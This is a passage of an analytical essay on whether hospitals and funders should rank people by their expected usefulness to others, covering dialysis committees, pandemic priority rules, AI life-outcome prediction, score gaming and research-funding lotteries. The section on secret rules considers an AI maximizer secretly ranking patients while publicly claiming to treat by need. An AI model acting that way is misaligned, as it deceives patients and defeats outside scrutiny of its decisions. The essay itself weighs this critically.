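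These judgments aren't always hidden judgments of social worth. *Harveian Oration 2025* (2025), a lecture on the history of kidney medicine, calls Seattle an "unsatisfactory experiment" but describes something similar at the Royal Free Hospital in London. The nephrologist Stanley Shaldon later said that the patients best suited to long-term dialysis had a stable marriage, their own home, private transport and enough money. All of these could help someone keep up a hard treatment for years, but selecting patients for them would also have favored much the same people as selecting for respectability.

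Some places still consider social factors openly. *Use of the ‘Accountability for Reasonableness’ Approach to Improve Fairness* describes guidelines from South Africa's Western Cape, where the public health service can't afford to keep patients on dialysis indefinitely and so accepts those who are suitable for a transplant. The guidelines sort patients into three categories by medical and social factors. Unlike in Seattle, patients, lawyers, ethicists and laypeople helped write them, the public can read them, and patients can appeal.

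### Pandemic plans

Planners were more willing to consider people's usefulness in a pandemic, which creates a sudden need for particular workers. The American government's 2005 influenza plan gave first priority for vaccine to people who produced vaccines and treatments and people who delivered health care. Du Toit and Millum explain that the country would need these workers to make vaccine as fast as possible and to cope with a surge of patients.

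Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel gave usefulness a limited role in the framework they published in 2009. They surveyed eight simple principles, including lotteries, treating the sickest first, saving the most lives and instrumental value, and argued that none was enough alone. Their proposal, the complete lives system, is meant to give as many people as possible the chance to live through all of life's stages. It favors younger people, though adolescents and young adults come before infants. Priority also depends on prognosis and the number of lives saved, and a lottery can decide between people whose claims are roughly equal. Instrumental value counts only during a public health emergency, and only because saving certain workers would let more people live complete lives.

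Emanuel and several colleagues applied similar ideas to Covid-19 in 2020. Their first recommendation, which Zoloth (2021) quotes in a set of slides, was that in a pandemic "the value of maximizing benefits is most important". They also recommended that tests, protective equipment, treatments and vaccines go first to front-line health workers and to people who keep critical infrastructure running, especially those who are hard to replace. They based this priority on the workers' role in the response, and warned against extending it to the rich, the famous or the powerful, some of whom had already got tests ahead of medical staff. For patients with a similar prognosis, they preferred random selection to first come, first served.

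Rhodes, in *Pandemic Justice*, objected that the four values behind these recommendations were inconsistent. These values are maximizing benefits, treating people equally, rewarding instrumental value and giving priority to the worst off. They do conflict in some cases, but a hospital can hold several values and trade one off against another. The objection is stronger if the hospital has no rule for making these trade-offs, because staff must then improvise when the values conflict.

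### Vaccines, ventilators and a lottery

When Covid-19 vaccines arrived in December 2020, the committee that advises the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention put health workers and residents of long-term care homes first. It chose health workers both to keep hospitals running and because they were exposed to the virus, and residents because so many of them were dying. People aged 75 and over came next, together with "frontline essential workers", a group of roughly 30 million that included police officers, teachers and grocery workers. Britain gave priority to fewer kinds of workers. It began with care home residents and their carers, moved on to people over 80 and health and social care staff, and then went mostly by age and medical risk.

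The longer American list used a looser definition of a key worker. A grocery store needs staff in a pandemic, but it can usually replace a cashier more easily than a hospital can replace an intensive care nurse. As a list of essential occupations grows, it comes closer to ranking jobs by their general value. It is difficult to say whether the extra priority saved lives, because countries differed in many other ways and none tested one priority order against another.

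Planners disagreed about whether health workers should get priority for ventilators. New York State's 2015 guidelines gave them no priority, partly because workers sick enough to need a ventilator were unlikely to recover in time to help, and partly because they might use up all the ventilators. A 2020 model policy from the University of Pittsburgh suggested giving some priority, for example in a tie, to people vital to the acute care response. Few American hospitals formally rationed ventilators, so there is little evidence about whether such a priority would have returned anyone to work.

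Some ethicists argued in 2021 that neither a health worker's future usefulness nor gratitude for past service could override the commitment to value every life equally. They added that a policy favoring health workers might deepen distrust of hospitals even if nobody ever used it. *In Defense of Instrumental Value* (2021), a response, asked why this argument didn't also rule out giving health workers priority for protective equipment, which the ethicists supported. If putting a nurse first for a ventilator fails to value lives equally, putting her first for a mask would seem to as well.

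Fenton justifies giving health workers priority for masks as a fair return for the risks they take for the rest of us, since masks reduce those risks. Timing gives another reason to treat masks and vaccines differently from ventilators. Suppose a surge lasts eight weeks and each intensive care nurse saves one extra life for every week she works. Without a vaccine, she has a 20% chance of missing two weeks. If the vaccine would prevent this, vaccinating her before the surge saves an expected 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 lives, so 100 doses for nurses would save about 40 patients. Now suppose she falls ill in the second week and needs three weeks on a ventilator and two months to recover. Her life matters just as much, but she returns after the surge is over, so giving her the ventilator saves no extra patients during it. A promise of ventilators might still reduce absenteeism, as Emanuel and colleagues suggested,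 but planners would need evidence that it did.

Lotteries came back during the pandemic. In December 2021, Pennsylvania's health department told a Pittsburgh-based hospital system that it would receive 450 doses of an antibody drug for preventing Covid-19. The first round would reach less than 1% of eligible patients. *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody* describes how the system allocated the drug by weighted lottery, which gives some people better odds than others but leaves everyone with a chance. The state's goals for such drugs included both giving every eligible person a chance and benefiting the community, so its officials didn't think a lottery required them to ignore effects on other people.

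*What if some patients are more "important" than others?* (2022) proposes a return to weighing the importance of individual patients, with Seattle as a precedent. Ventilators may have to be allocated within hours or even minutes, and the paper concedes that a large committee could not once have met that quickly, but argues that digital technology now makes it possible. Critics of the Seattle committee, however, didn't complain that it was slow. Its members spent an hour and a half on five candidates and still felt they knew too little about them.

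## Why a maximizer might refrain: error, bias and incentives

Even someone who cares only about outcomes could decide against ranking people, because the practice might do more harm than good. This could be true even if the ranking were done by an AI with access to people's medical, tax and school records. Such an AI would know far more about them than the Seattle committee did, so a maximizer might expect it to do better. The case for refraining applies indirect consequentialism, the view that outcomes are what matter, but that following certain rules produces better outcomes than calculating case by case. Beckstead's rule-following financial trader is a small example.

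### Hare's archangel

The philosopher R. M. Hare gave the best-known account of why a utilitarian might follow rules. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he distinguished two levels of thought. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles they learned growing up, such as keeping promises, and feel guilty when they don't. At the critical level, they work out what would be best for everyone affected. They need critical thinking to choose their principles and to decide what to do when principles conflict. The rest of the time, Hare thought, people usually do more good by following their principles, because they have limited time and information and easily persuade themselves that whatever suits them is best for everyone.

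Hare imagined an "archangel" with superhuman knowledge and powers of thought, and no human weaknesses. The archangel can see at once which action is best, so it needs no intuitive principles. The "prole", at the other extreme, can't think critically at all and has to learn principles from other people. Hare thought we all resemble both characters to some extent.

If a doctor on a night shift departs from the usual criteria because one patient seems especially useful, she may be wrong about him, or she may simply like people who resemble her. A utilitarian could therefore want her to follow a rule against considering usefulness, even if breaking it would occasionally save more lives.

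A capable AI is closer to the archangel in some respects. It can compare thousands of patients in seconds, and it has no friends on the ward to favor. But it may lack the archangel's knowledge, because the facts that determine someone's impact may be missing from its data or may not exist yet. It may also have learned biases from the records it was trained on. Some reasons for the rule don't depend on the decision-maker's limitations. If sick people would avoid a hospital that ranked them, an archangel would foresee this and might advise the hospital not to rank anyone.

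### Predicting how lives turn out

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, tested how well researchers can predict people's lives. Their Fragile Families Challenge used a long-running study of children born in large American cities around 2000. Teams received 12,942 variables about each of 4,242 families, covering the years from the child's birth to age nine. For half of the families, they also received six outcomes from when the child was 15, such as school grades, eviction and a parent's layoff. They had to predict the same outcomes for the other families, and 160 teams submitted valid entries.

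The organizers scored the entries by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than predicting the average for everyone. The best entries scored about 0.2 for grades and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. For well-calibrated predictions, these scores correspond to correlations of roughly 0.45 and 0.22. A simple model did almost as well with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or of something similar.

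The children who were hardest to predict were often far from the average, such as those with unusually high or low grades. This is discouraging for ranking people by impact, because the people a maximizer most wants to identify are also exceptional.

To find out why the predictions were so poor, Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, interviewed 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades were far from what the best model had predicted. They also divided the expected squared error of a prediction into two parts:

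E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

Here Y is the outcome, X is all the recorded data about a person, and f(X) is the prediction. The term E[Var(Y | X)] is the irreducible error, which comes from differences between people with identical records. The last term is the learning error, or how far the prediction is from the true average for people with the same record. A better algorithm can reduce only the learning error.

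The interviews showed where some of the irreducible error came from. A girl the researchers call Bella had a happy childhood, but her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella dropped out of high school. A boy called Charles had a predicted grade average of 3.15 out of 4 but reported 1.75. He had spent that term taking online classes in the basement, where he often played video games, and his grades recovered after his mother banned him from working there. Surveys of the children's first nine years couldn't have recorded these events, which happened later. In other cases the surveys had missed something, such as the elderly neighbor who got a girl called Lola ready for school every morning.

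More data might not solve the problem. Data on more people would reduce the learning error but not the irreducible error. Recording more about each person would reduce the irreducible error, but could increase the learning error because fewer people would have similar records to learn from. Lundberg and colleagues expect better predictions when the outcome's past value is a good guide to its future value, or when the prediction covers a very short period. Both conditions favor key-worker priority. It is much easier to predict whether a working surgeon, if well, will operate next week than what a chemist will contribute over a lifetime.

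Others hoped that much larger datasets would help. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) describes life2vec, a model trained on Danish government records covering about six million people. The model treats a life as a sequence of events, such as a diagnosis or a new job, and processes them much as a language model processes words. Using records from 2008 to 2015, it predicted which people aged 30 to 55 would die in the next four years. It scored 0.41 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, beating the alternatives by 11%. Such predictions could help a hospital estimate b(i), the direct benefit of treatment, but they would be much less useful for estimating what patients would do for other people if they survived.

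### What newer models achieve

In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 24 billion parameters on the life histories of about 65,000 people in Germany. Given part of someone's history, the model predicted the next recorded event, such as a job change, birth or diagnosis, correctly 61.6% of the time, compared with 58.2% for the best conventional method. It got both the event and the person's age right 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0%. The improvement in timing is large, but the model still got the next event wrong in nearly two cases out of five.

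*Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest in which 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child within three years. The organizers scored entries by F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the people who have a child and most of the people it picks have one. The best model using government records scored 0.59. It found 64% of the people who had a child, but only 55% of the people it picked had one. A fine-tuned language model and a successor to life2vec each scored 0.57, slightly below a more conventional method. The best model using survey data from far fewer people scored 0.76.

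The organizers also simulated the role of chance in conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure. Even if a model had everyone's age, partnership status and intentions, and chance were the only other factor, its maximum score would be between 0.86 and 0.96. Chance explains only part of the shortfall, so better data or methods could still help. The entries date from 2024, and later models might do better.

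Poor predictions do not seem to be limited to the outcomes in these contests. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, trained thousands of models for each of 484 outcomes in the Fragile Families data. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31% of the outcomes the predictions were no better than guessing the average. Household income was an exception, with an R² of 0.53. The researchers used standard machine learning, and they say it is an open question how newer AI methods would perform on these data.

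None of these studies gave a leading 2026 model the full records of a whole population, so nobody knows how well such a model would do. The studies also didn't try to predict each person's expected effect on everyone else, which a maximizer needs to know and which depends on how replaceable that person is. Even a perfect prediction that a surgeon will perform 100 operations next year wouldn't show how many of them her colleagues would have done if she hadn't.

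### Predicting scientific work

Scientists may be easier to rank than other people because they leave unusually good records of their work. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (2016), Sinatra and colleagues used citations to measure impact across the careers of thousands of scientists. They found that a scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be any paper in the sequence they published. Great papers tend to come early in a career mainly because scientists publish more then. Yet some scientists consistently had more impact than others. In the researchers' model, a paper's impact is the product of luck and a factor that stays roughly constant throughout the scientist's career.

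A hospital could therefore learn something from an established scientist's record, but not whether her best work was still to come. It would have few papers from which to estimate a young scientist's constant factor. An older scientist who keeps publishing could still produce her best paper, so age alone would be a poor reason to give her lower priority.

Grant reviewers have the advantage of reading detailed plans for the work. *Big Names or Big Ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) examined more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health. Among funded projects, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations and 7% fewer publications, even after controlling for applicants' past records. But Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalyzed the data for proposals that reviewers had placed in the top fifth, and found that the scores were poor at identifying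 the most productive projects. Reviewers are apparently better at recognizing weaker proposals than at choosing among strong ones. Neither analysis could show what the rejected applicants would have done with the money.

AI models have similar trouble. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) tested models on scientific advances that came after their training data ended. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 picked the mechanism behind an advance 79.2% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But when asked whether an advance would occur at all, the models were right only 43.5% to 52.6% of the time, less than the 57% they would have scored by always answering "no".

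Ding, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *FAME*, found that leading language models couldn't reliably tell high-impact papers from ordinary ones. The researchers did better on 3,200 papers with a method that tracks how scientific topics develop over time. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes small models that learned to forecast which of several research ideas would work better, and did at least as well as leading models. That study covers only language-processing research, where benchmarks show fairly quickly which idea worked better. Forecasts are likely to improve fastest in fields with such quick and clear results, but most ways of helping people don't produce them.

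### The top scorer of 100

Suppose a hospital scores 100 patients on how much good they will do for others, and the scores have a correlation of 0.3 with the good they would really do. That is equivalent to an R² of 0.09, which is between the better and worse results of the Fragile Families Challenge. Measure both the scores and the true impact in standard deviations from the average, and assume that both follow a bell curve. The highest of the 100 scores will be about 2.5 standard deviations above average. But the expected impact of the person who has that score is only

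0.3 × 2.5 = 0.75

standard deviations above average. Most of the top scorer's apparent lead is luck or error, and statisticians call the correction for it shrinkage.

Suppose that the average patient would go on to save two other people, with a standard deviation of one. The top scorer seems likely to save 4.5 people, but the correct expectation is 2.75. The top scorer has about a one-in-five chance of doing less good than the average patient, and only about a one-in-20 chance of doing the most good of the 100 patients.

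The correction can change who gets the dose. Suppose the drug has a 70% chance of curing the top scorer and is certain to cure a patient with an average score. Counting the patient's own life as 1, V is 1 + 2 = 3 for the average patient. If the hospital took the top score at face value, V would be 0.7 × (1 + 4.5) = 3.85 for the top scorer, who would get the dose. Shrinkage lowers the top scorer's V to 0.7 × (1 + 2.75) ≈ 2.6, so the average patient should get the dose.

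A careful maximizer would make this correction, because V(i) is supposed to be an expected value. If the two patients were equally likely to recover, the top scorer would still be the better choice, by an average of 0.75 lives. Prediction error reduces the benefit of ranking, so other drawbacks can more easily outweigh it, but error alone doesn't give a maximizer a reason to toss a coin.

Even weak predictions can be very valuable to a maximizer if impact is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few people do far more good than everyone else. Suppose one candidate in 100 would save 1,000 lives and each of the others would save one. Choosing at random saves about 11 lives on average. A score that raises the chance of picking the exceptional candidate from 1% to 3% increases this to about 31 lives, even though it still picks an ordinary candidate 97% of the time. People fund research projects that are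 unlikely to succeed partly for this reason.

But weak predictions about rare people are also difficult to check. To be reasonably sure that the score had raised the success rate from 1% to 3%, the hospital would need to follow several hundred people chosen by score and as many chosen at random. The errors may also have a heavy tail. If a mistake in the records makes two ordinary candidates look just like the exceptional one, two-thirds of the people who look exceptional are ordinary. The maximizer would still give them priority if it trusted these figures, but whether it should trust them depends on evidence that would take a long time to collect.

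### Work that leaves no record

Better predictions don't help if they predict the wrong thing. Brock points out that people undervalue work done at home, mostly by women, compared with paid work, and that this would almost certainly distort estimates of the indirect benefits of treating men and women. Suppose a hospital must choose whether to treat an accountant or a woman who looks after her mother, who has dementia. The accountant's salary is in the tax records, but the woman's work may not appear in any database. If the hospital used income to measure impact, it would conclude that she contributes nothing, even if it forecast her income perfectly.

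Cantrell and colleagues found that income is relatively easy to predict, which makes it a tempting measure and increases the risk. Liu and colleagues' model also reproduced the gender wage gap and the "motherhood penalty", the loss of earnings that women tend to suffer after having children, although nobody had designed it to. This makes it a more accurate description of German society, but a hospital that used such a model to rank patients by future earnings would rank mothers lower because they had spent time caring for other people.

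*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer and colleagues, 2019) examines software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The software predicted fairly accurately how much patients' care would cost, but it used cost as a stand-in for how ill they were, and cost was a poor measure of need. Because health systems had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

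Du Toit and Millum accept that there is often little data on indirect benefits, but they don't think policymakers should therefore ignore them. If policymakers treated these benefits as relevant, they would have an incentive to collect the data. This is a reasonable answer for care work, since surveys can measure how people spend their time. But the hospital would have to either start ranking before it had good data or wait until it did. It would also have to decide how far to follow the consequences. Brock sees no obvious stopping point, and estimates become less reliable the further they extend. If the hospital counted only this year's wages, the accountant would come first, but if it included the cost of a nursing home for the mother, her daughter might.

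### Predictions that come true because people act on them

A score can also look accurate because it determined who got the resources. Suppose 100 equally able people apply for 50 places to train as surgeons, and the training program chooses them by a random score. Ten years later, the 50 with the highest scores are saving lives as surgeons, and none of the others are. In a model trained on all 100 careers, the score would perfectly predict who became a surgeon.

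Hospitals would face a worse version of this problem. If a hospital denies the dose to people with low scores, many of them will die, and nobody will find out what they would have done if they had lived. The hospital would therefore discover hardly any of its mistakes about the people it let die, though it would discover some about the people it saved.

More accurate AI wouldn't solve this, because a model that perfectly predicted outcomes under the current system would predict success for the people the system favors. To learn what the others could do, the hospital or training program would have to help some of them too, for instance by awarding some places at random. A maximizer has a reason to do this even if it gives fairness no weight, because the information would improve its later decisions. And if the training is mostly what makes people useful, choosing trainees by lottery would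 do almost as much good as choosing those with the best predictions.

### Gaming the score and losing trust

Once people know a score affects their treatment, they have a reason to raise it. In the Dutch birth study, a model that used only people's answers about whether and when they intended to have children scored 0.64, not far below the best model's 0.76. Those participants had little to gain by lying, but if a hospital gave priority to people who intended to train as nurses or care for their parents, many more patients would say they had such plans.

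If people in the earlier example inflated their scores by amounts unrelated to their true impact, and those amounts varied as much as the original scores did, the correlation between score and impact would fall from 0.3 to 0.3/√2, or about 0.21. The top scorer's expected impact would fall from 0.75 to about 0.53 standard deviations above average. It would fall further if the most useful people were too busy to work on their scores.

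Some responses to a score are beneficial. If nurses get priority for vaccines, more people may become nurses, which would count in favor of the policy. But it is usually easier to look useful than to become useful. This is less of a problem for a narrow rule that favors key workers, because a hospital can check whether someone works in its intensive care unit but can't easily check whether someone is a good influence on their neighbors.

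Doctors may also cheat on their patients' behalf. In 2012, it emerged that doctors at several German transplant centers had falsified data to move their patients up the waiting list for a liver. Germany had 1,200 deceased organ donors in 2011 and 876 in 2013, according to the DSO, the foundation that coordinates donation there. The scandal may not explain the whole decline, but it illustrates how manipulating a ranking can reduce the supply of what the ranking is supposed to distribute.

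Open and honest rankings could also put people off. Du Toit and Millum recognize that fewer people might agree to donate organs if recipients' usefulness affected who got them, though they say this would depend on which benefits counted. Donors might not object to priority for a patient with a small child, for example, but might well object to priority for high earners. Du Toit and Millum add that a fall in donations might be a reason to rethink the policy.

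Patients' trust matters for the same reason. Suppose a health system treats 10,000 seriously ill people a year, and ranking them by expected impact saves 20 more lives than treating them by need. If 1% of them delay seeking treatment because they expect a low rank, and a fifth of those people die as a result, the system loses 100 × 0.2 = 20 lives and the gain disappears. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how patients would respond to such a ranking. But even a system that predicted everyone's impact perfectly would have to count these deaths, because patients unlikely to rank highly would have good reason to fear accurate scores.

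### Secret rules

If ranking people does harm mainly because they know about it, a maximizer might rank them secretly while telling them it doesn't. The utilitarian philosopher Henry Sidgwick accepted this kind of conclusion in *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874. He thought it could be right to do secretly what would be wrong to do openly, since an open act may set a bad example or weaken a useful rule. He added that this opinion "should itself be kept comparatively secret", because most people would apply it badly.

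Bernard Williams called the secret use of a utilitarian principle "Government House utilitarianism", comparing it to the way colonial officials governed by principles they did not disclose to their subjects. Rawls required principles of justice to be public, so that people could know and accept the terms on which they lived together. For both philosophers, a hospital that secretly ranked its patients would be treating them as people to manage. A maximizer can reply that this objection isn't about outcomes, and that colonial officials did harm largely because they were wrong about what was good for the people they ruled.

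De Lazari-Radek and Singer defended Sidgwick in *Secrecy in Consequentialism* (2010). They argued that if only consequences matter, and publicity changes the consequences, it must sometimes be right to do secretly what it would be wrong to do openly. They also thought this helped explain why we condemn some acts that consequentialism permits. It is usually good that people disapprove of breaking useful rules, so we should expect to feel disapproval even in the rare case where breaking one is right. This seems to me a sound defense of what consequentialism implies. Consequentialism would allow a doctor to save the surgeon and say she had tossed a coin, if she was certain that nobody would ever find out.

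It gives much less support to a secret policy, because a policy is harder to hide than a single decision. If each secret decision has an independent one-in-10,000 chance of being discovered, the chance that at least one of 10,000 is discovered is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. Discovery would cast doubt on every decision the system had made, and perhaps on other hospitals that used it.

The AI could lose people's trust before it ranked anyone. If they knew it would secretly break its public rules whenever it calculated that doing so was safe and useful, they couldn't rely on its assurance that it treated patients by need. A clean record would not reassure them, because a system that broke the rule without leaving evidence could have one too. A maximizer that needed patients' trust would therefore have a reason to let outsiders inspect how it makes decisions, even though this would prevent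 the rare secret exception that Sidgwick would have approved.

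## Funding people for what they may achieve

Many funders openly choose people for the good they are likely to do for others, which a hospital would struggle to do. Scholarships, fellowships and research grants go to applicants who show promise. Rejected applicants may complain that the judges underrated their promise, but they rarely object to being judged on it.

### People instead of projects

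The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity that funds biomedical research, appoints scientists as "investigators" and lets them choose their own problems. Its judges look mainly at what a scientist has done and might do next, not at a detailed plan. In its 2024 competition it chose 26 people, each of whom gets about $11 million over seven years. Anonymous nominators suggest people for the MacArthur Foundation's fellowships, which don't take applications. A committee looks for exceptional creativity and the promise of more, and each fellow gets $800,000 to spend as they like.

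The later success of MacArthur fellows is weak evidence of the money's effect, because the foundation picks people who are already succeeding. HHMI's results are easier to interpret. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 HHMI investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied mostly on ordinary government grants. Those grants typically paid for a specified project over three to five years. HHMI appointments lasted five years and the first review was lenient, so investigators could try things that might fail.

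The researchers weighted the comparison group to match the HHMI investigators' earlier records. They estimated that an HHMI appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number that ranked in the top 1% by citations by 96%. The investigators also had more flops, meaning papers that did worse than anything they had published before. A maximizer would accept the flops if the successes were valuable enough.

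But HHMI didn't choose its investigators at random, and its judges may have noticed promise that the publication records didn't show. It also gave them generous funding and prestige, so the freedom to change direction may not explain the whole difference. Everyone in both groups had already won something important, so the study is evidence about how to support talented people once someone has identified them.

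### Talent that goes unused

To study wasted talent, researchers need a measure of talent that doesn't depend on later success. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) used scores from the International Mathematical Olympiad, where high school students from many countries attempt the same six problems for up to 42 points. They tracked the doctorates, publications and citations of 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000.

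Contest scores predicted later work fairly well. Each extra point was associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of earning a doctorate in mathematics and with 2.6% more publications. Gold medalists who earned a mathematics doctorate were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, as graduates of the ten leading doctoral programs.

But among contestants with the same score, those from low-income countries were 16 percentage points less likely than those from high-income countries to get a doctorate in mathematics. They also produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations. Agarwal and Gaule calculated that if contestants from poorer countries had published as much as those from rich ones, the whole group would have produced about 10% more publications.

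Lack of opportunity may not explain the entire gap. Students in poorer countries may enter the contest to get into a good university, with less interest in mathematics itself, or they may train harder for it, so that the same score reflects less ability. Some may have gone into other work that was just as valuable, but Agarwal and Gaule looked for medalists in other academic fields and in visible industry jobs, and found no evidence that those from poorer countries were more likely to be there.

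The contest also misses a great deal of talent, because a gifted child whose school never enters anyone has no score to compare. High-income countries had about 15% of the world's population but supplied 48% of the contestants and 64% of the gold medalists.

A maximizer could easily misread these figures as a reason to fund the person likely to achieve the most, rather than the person whose achievements the funding would increase the most. In an invented example, a funder has one doctoral scholarship and two contestants with equal scores. The one from a rich country will publish ten papers with the scholarship and nine without it, because someone else would pay for her studies. The one from a poor country will publish seven with it and none without it. Choosing the first contestant because she will publish more gains one paper, while choosing the second gains seven. It is usually much easier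 to predict what someone will achieve than how a grant would change it.

Finding talented people doesn't guarantee that help will reach them, either. *Developing Math Talent Worldwide* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 620 gifted students from 44 countries, nominated by national olympiad organizations. Some got an 18-week course in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement, and the rest studied equivalent materials on their own. The offer of a course raised final exam results by only 0.16 standard deviations, enough to move a median student to about the 56th percentile.

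Roughly half of those offered the course barely took part. For students who engaged fully, Agarwal and Gaule estimated a gain of 0.66 standard deviations, which would move an average student to about the 75th percentile. A funder would have trouble offering places only to students who would use them, because what the researchers knew about the students beforehand explained only about a tenth of the variation in engagement. The trial measured learning, so it is too early to know whether the course will lead to any discoveries.

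### A head start that grows

Early success can also bring later success by itself. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied a Dutch program for researchers who had finished their doctorates within the past three years. Reviewers scored the applicants, and the research council funded those above a cutoff. Applicants just above and below it had nearly identical scores, so any large later difference between them was probably due to the grant.

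Over the next eight years, the narrow winners collected more than twice as much research funding as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000. This was partly because the losers applied less often for later grants. Anyone who compared the two groups' records at the end would have thought the winners much more promising, though reviewers had hardly been able to tell them apart at the start.

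This counts against ranking people by their past funding or prizes, but it doesn't show that early grants go to the wrong people, since the finding concerns only applicants near the cutoff. Losing a grant also doesn't always do lasting harm. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared applicants who narrowly won or lost grants from the US National Institutes of Health. The losers were more likely to disappear from the grant system, but those who stayed wrote more highly cited papers than the winners. The setback may have motivated them, but a maximizer would still have to count the work of those who left.

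### Drawing lots

If reviewers can't reliably rank the strong applicants, a funder can draw lots among them. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has done this since 2013 for its Explorer Grants, which support unusual ideas. A panel checks that each proposal is workable and could transform its field, and the council draws lots among those that pass. The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only for applications near the funding line that its panels can't rank.

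Liu and colleagues (2020), in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, surveyed applicants for Explorer Grants. Of the 126 who replied, 63% accepted the lottery for those grants, but only 40% favored one for other kinds of grant. Support was higher among those who had won. Most said the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on their applications, so it may save less effort than its advocates hope.

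A lottery doesn't by itself stop a head start from growing, because the winner still has the money and the loser doesn't. But if later reviewers know that chance decided the first grant, they have no reason to treat it as a sign of merit. A lottery also makes no use of what the reviewers do know, so much good could be lost if a few applicants will do most of it. Funding the few outstanding proposals directly and drawing lots among the middle-ranked ones avoids most of that loss.

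### The PELTIV draft

In 2019, someone leaked a document from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) to Carla Zoe Cremer, a researcher who later became a prominent critic of the organization. CEA coordinates much of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible. The document, which Cremer described in Vox's *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), was a draft of a system for scoring attendees of the movement's conferences by "Potential Expected Long-Term Instrumental Value", or PELTIV.

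CEA staff were to use the scores to find people likely to become highly dedicated to the movement, and to share the list with 80,000 Hours, the career advice organization. The draft had one table for people who might give money and another for people who might work for the movement. It covered integrity, strategic judgment, independence, conscientiousness, IQ and being "value-aligned", roughly meaning sharing the movement's outlook. People earned points for IQ only if it was above 120, and lost points for an IQ of 100. Work on global poverty or climate change scored low, while work on AI or at effective altruist organizations scored highest.

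The drafters had used real people as test cases, marking them with a dollar sign, and Cremer recognized their names. The exchange rate was 13 points to 1,000 "pledge equivalents" or 3 million "aligned dollars", so one point was worth about $230,000. The drafters plainly doubted their figures, since they called one table "crappy" and "uncalibrated".

Cremer saw the draft as a sign that the movement's idea of a good member had changed. Early members had competed over how many mosquito nets they had paid for, and later ones over how many machine learning papers they had co-written. She objected more broadly to maximizing any flawed measure. A small error in a measure does little harm until people start to optimize for it, and if the goal lies in the far future, nobody will ever find out that the measure was wrong. She also thought a movement that sought out like-minded people would hear less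 evidence against its views. Points for being value-aligned would make this worse, because the people best placed to notice a mistake in the score would tend to score badly.

The person behind the draft told Cremer that CEA had discarded the measure. He agreed that the community should hear about it, but according to her, it never did. She thought that other measures, such as "highly engaged EA", had replaced it. *What is a HEA*, a forum discussion, gives CEA's definition of that term as people who care impartially about others, think carefully about how to help and take significant action. This definition describes what people already do, which is much less ambitious than estimating the value of what they will do.

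When Griffes (2023) posted a link to *How effective altruists ignored risk* on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader asked CEA what information it collected about people and who could see it. A second reader argued that PELTIV was essentially a contact database like those most charities keep, and gave the example that Greenpeace might record that a student has little money now but could become a donor later. The first reader replied that such databases probably don't include guesses at people's IQs. A third said he would be happy to lose opportunities because of a guess like that, since he had joined the movement to give opportunities rather than get them.

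CEA has defended selecting people by impact in general terms, in a post about how it handles applications. It wrote that its programs exist "to have a positive impact on the world", not to serve the community as an end goal. It admitted that many of its judgments about applicants are subjective and that it wrongly accepts some and wrongly rejects others. The post reasonably explains why a conference turns away people who would enjoy it, but it doesn't address PELTIV or explain why staff would need a single number for each person.

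PELTIV was an attempt to estimate what the notation for patients calls E[ΔW₋ᵢ], a person's expected effect on everyone else, with no term for the person's own benefit. But its points for alignment and for jobs inside the movement measured usefulness to the movement, which is the same as a person's effect on everyone else only if the movement is right about what does the most good.

### A loan and a life

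Mogensen imagines a donor using Kiva, a nonprofit through which people lend small sums to entrepreneurs and students on low incomes. The donor lends to someone who wants to study medicine instead of someone who wants to study English, because doctors do more good. Few people would mind. But Mogensen expects that we would hesitate if the donor could save the life of either a future doctor or a future English teacher, and chose the doctor for the same reason.

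Mogensen's own theory doesn't justify treating the two cases differently. He objects to the message that ranking patients sends within a society, and he thinks a donor in another country sends no such message in either case. He therefore attributes the lingering unease to habit. Children often believe that things couldn't have had different names, and he thinks adults similarly mistake the meaning health care has in their own country for one it must have everywhere. He may be right, but other explanations are worth testing first.

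The stakes alone may not explain the difference, even though the student who doesn't get the loan is still alive. People accept selection by promise even when a great deal is at stake. A place in a doctoral program, for example, may be a poor student's only chance at a scientific career. And people would probably object if a public hospital let future doctors skip the line to have a wart removed, even though very little is at stake.

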